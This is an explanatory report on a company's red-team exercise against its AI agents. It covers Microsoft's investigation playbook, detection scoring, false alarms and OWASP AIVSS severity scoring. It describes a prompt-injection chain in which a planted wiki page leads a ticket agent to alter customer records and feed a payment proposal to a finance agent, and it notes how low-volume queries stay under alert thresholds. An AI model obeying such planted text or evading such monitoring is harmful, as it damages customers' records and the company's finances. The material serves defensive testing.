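Microsoft (2026) published advice in March on detecting and responding to prompt abuse, its term for input that manipulates an AI system into unintended behaviour. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that small differences in phrasing can change what a system does while leaving "little or no obvious trace".

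In June, Microsoft (2026) followed with a playbook for investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. An investigator works in three steps:

1. **Scope:** find out who used the system, when, and through which service.
2. **Context:** find out which files, messages and other resources it touched, and whether that fits the person's work.
3. **Signal:** look at alerts, such as a suspected prompt injection, in the light of the first two steps.

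This order suits the start of Marlpit's attack. The warehouse employee's questions about payments might not trigger an alert, but an investigator who saw a warehouse account opening finance procedures would have reason to look further.

The playbook needs to account for a gap in the audit logs. According to the news site TechInformed, they record who did what and which resources Copilot used, but not the full text of prompts and answers. Investigators have to get that text from one of two separate Microsoft products, Purview eDiscovery or DSPM for AI. Before the exercise, Marlpit should confirm that it has access to one of them and that the text will still be available when the team needs it.

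TechInformed adds that Microsoft treats a jailbreak flag as a possible signal, not a confirmed attack. The playbook also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users and automated work can produce the same pattern. An attacker who asks five questions a day would stay far below that threshold.

Under the playbook, investigators list which agents are running, what data they are allowed to use, and which ones accept requests from people who haven't logged in. The last group is hard to investigate because the logs may not show who made a request. Microsoft's announcement gives no figures for how quickly or accurately investigators work with the method, so an exercise would be a good way for a company to measure both. The exercise would cover only the Microsoft part of Marlpit's systems. If the ticket agent runs on another supplier's platform,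 Marlpit has to link that platform's logs itself.

### Scoring detection

The test copy has no defenders, so the team scores detection on its few live attempts. "Detected" is too vague a result, because a log entry that nobody reads does little to stop an attack. A scale shows where the response broke down:

| Level | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing recorded the step | The log omits which page the agent read |
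| 1 | A record exists | The message to the finance agent is in a log |
| 2 | Software raised an alert | A rule flags a message with no invoice |
| 3 | A person recognised an attack | A defender traces the message to the wiki edit |
| 4 | The defenders contained it | The attack can go no further |

Each step of the plan gets its own level. A defence that scores 3 on the wiki edit and 0 on everything after it has one chance to catch the attacker.

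An average detection time that leaves out unnoticed attempts makes the defence look better than it was. Suppose the defenders notice one of three live attempts after 30 hours and still haven't noticed the other two when the exercise ends. The average would be 30 hours. Marlpit should instead report one detection in three attempts, the time it took, and how long the other two had gone unnoticed when the exercise ended. It should also compare the 30 hours with the speed of the attack, because a warning at 30 hours is too late if the approver normally clears the queue within four.

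Containment also has to cover every path still open. Disabling the ticket agent's service account stops that agent, but the false proposal may already be in the queue, and the document assistant can still read the planted page. The clock stops when the defenders have dealt with the agent, the proposal and the page.

False alarms also affect the score. Suppose a rule catches five of the six messages that the ticket agent sent because of the planted page, but also flags 1% of 2,000 genuine tickets a month, which makes 20 false alarms. If one real attack message arrives that month, only about 4% of alerts will be correct, and the staff may stop reading them. The team can estimate the detection and false-alarm rates by running the rule over logs from the test runs and from ordinary work.

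### Severity scores and the order of repair

Many companies rank software flaws with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10. It suits some flaws in agents better than others. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-ons for agents, reports mean CVSS scores of 3.57 for prompt injection and 1.84 for data exposure, both low enough that a company might leave such flaws unfixed for months. Its researchers propose a rival score, so they have an interest in showing that CVSS falls short. The flaws in Copilot that leaked mail scored much higher.

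OWASP's alternative is AIVSS, a vulnerability scoring system for AI agents. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The method starts from the CVSS score *C* and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*

AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1.00 if the flaw has been exploited in real attacks, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration and 0.50 if the flaw is theoretical. *M* is 1.00 with weak mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

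Marlpit might score its ticket agent like this:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Edits real records without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | A few tools, some of which write |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in tickets and pages drives its actions |
| Use of context | 0.5 | Relies on tickets and the wiki |
| Unpredictability | 1 | Followed the page in only half the runs that returned it |
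| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs cover part of the chain |
| Memory | 0.5 | Keeps notes only within a session |
| Changing identity | 0 | Always uses the same service account |
| Work with other agents | 0.5 | Messages one known agent |
| Self-modification | 0 | Can't change its own settings |

The sum is 5.5. If an assessor gives the flaw a CVSS score of 5.0, the uplift is 5 × 0.55 × 0.97 ≈ 2.7 and the AIVSS score is 7.7. That moves the flaw from Medium (4.0 to 6.9) to High (7.0 to 8.9).

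When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of concentrating on the original flaw. This is sound advice for Marlpit's ticket agent.

The arithmetic is harder to defend, because the identity factor can rise when a change reduces risk. A fixed service account scores zero for identity, even though that account lets a warehouse employee's ticket change any customer's record. If Marlpit made the agent take on the limited rights of each requester, the identity factor could rise to 0.5 and the score to 7.9. An assessor could offset the higher factor by lowering the CVSS score or crediting the change as a mitigation.

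The formula also compresses scores near the top of the scale. OWASP's first four worked examples have CVSS scores from 7.1 to 9.4, and all four end up Critical, at 9.4 or above. Two of them have *F* equal to 8. At that value, even a flaw with the lowest possible CVSS score, 0.1, scores 7.8, or High, if there is a working demonstration and mitigations are weak. Strong mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7, or Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and based on consensus, to be adjusted as companies report results.

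OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat two scores in the same band as equal, because the gaps between numbers have no fixed meaning. The warning is sensible, but the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that have the same limitation. Under this rule, a company whose findings are all Critical can't use the scores to decide which to fix first. OWASP is working on a companion method based on SSVC, in which an assessor answers a series of questions to reach a decision about repair.

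Using a language model to assign the scores adds another source of error. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of severity ratings for reported flaws, GPT-4o reached 49.58% accuracy and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at most 45.42%. Neither is a current model, and a newer one with tools calculated every score correctly in a few illustrative examples. *Narratives Mislead* recommends using the model only to choose the inputs and calculating the score with ordinary software. A person at Marlpit should still check the inputs, since they determine the score.

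None of these scores uses the rates that the exercise measured. Marlpit can rank its findings more directly by asking what each one lets an attacker do, what still stands in the way, and whether anyone noticed:

| Finding | Measured | What still stands in the way | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text can change a customer's record | 6 of 20 runs | Nothing | Remove the agent's right to edit records |
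| Planted text can lead to a payment proposal | 2 of 20 runs | The approver | Typed messages and a payee check |
| Warehouse staff can read how payments begin | Every attempt | Further steps | Restrict the most detailed pages |

The record change should be fixed first because it happens immediately and without approval. Marlpit can remove the permission in the account's settings while the team builds the payee check. The payment is the most alarming finding, but a person still has to approve it. The third finding would rank first by success rate, but reading a procedure does little harm by itself.
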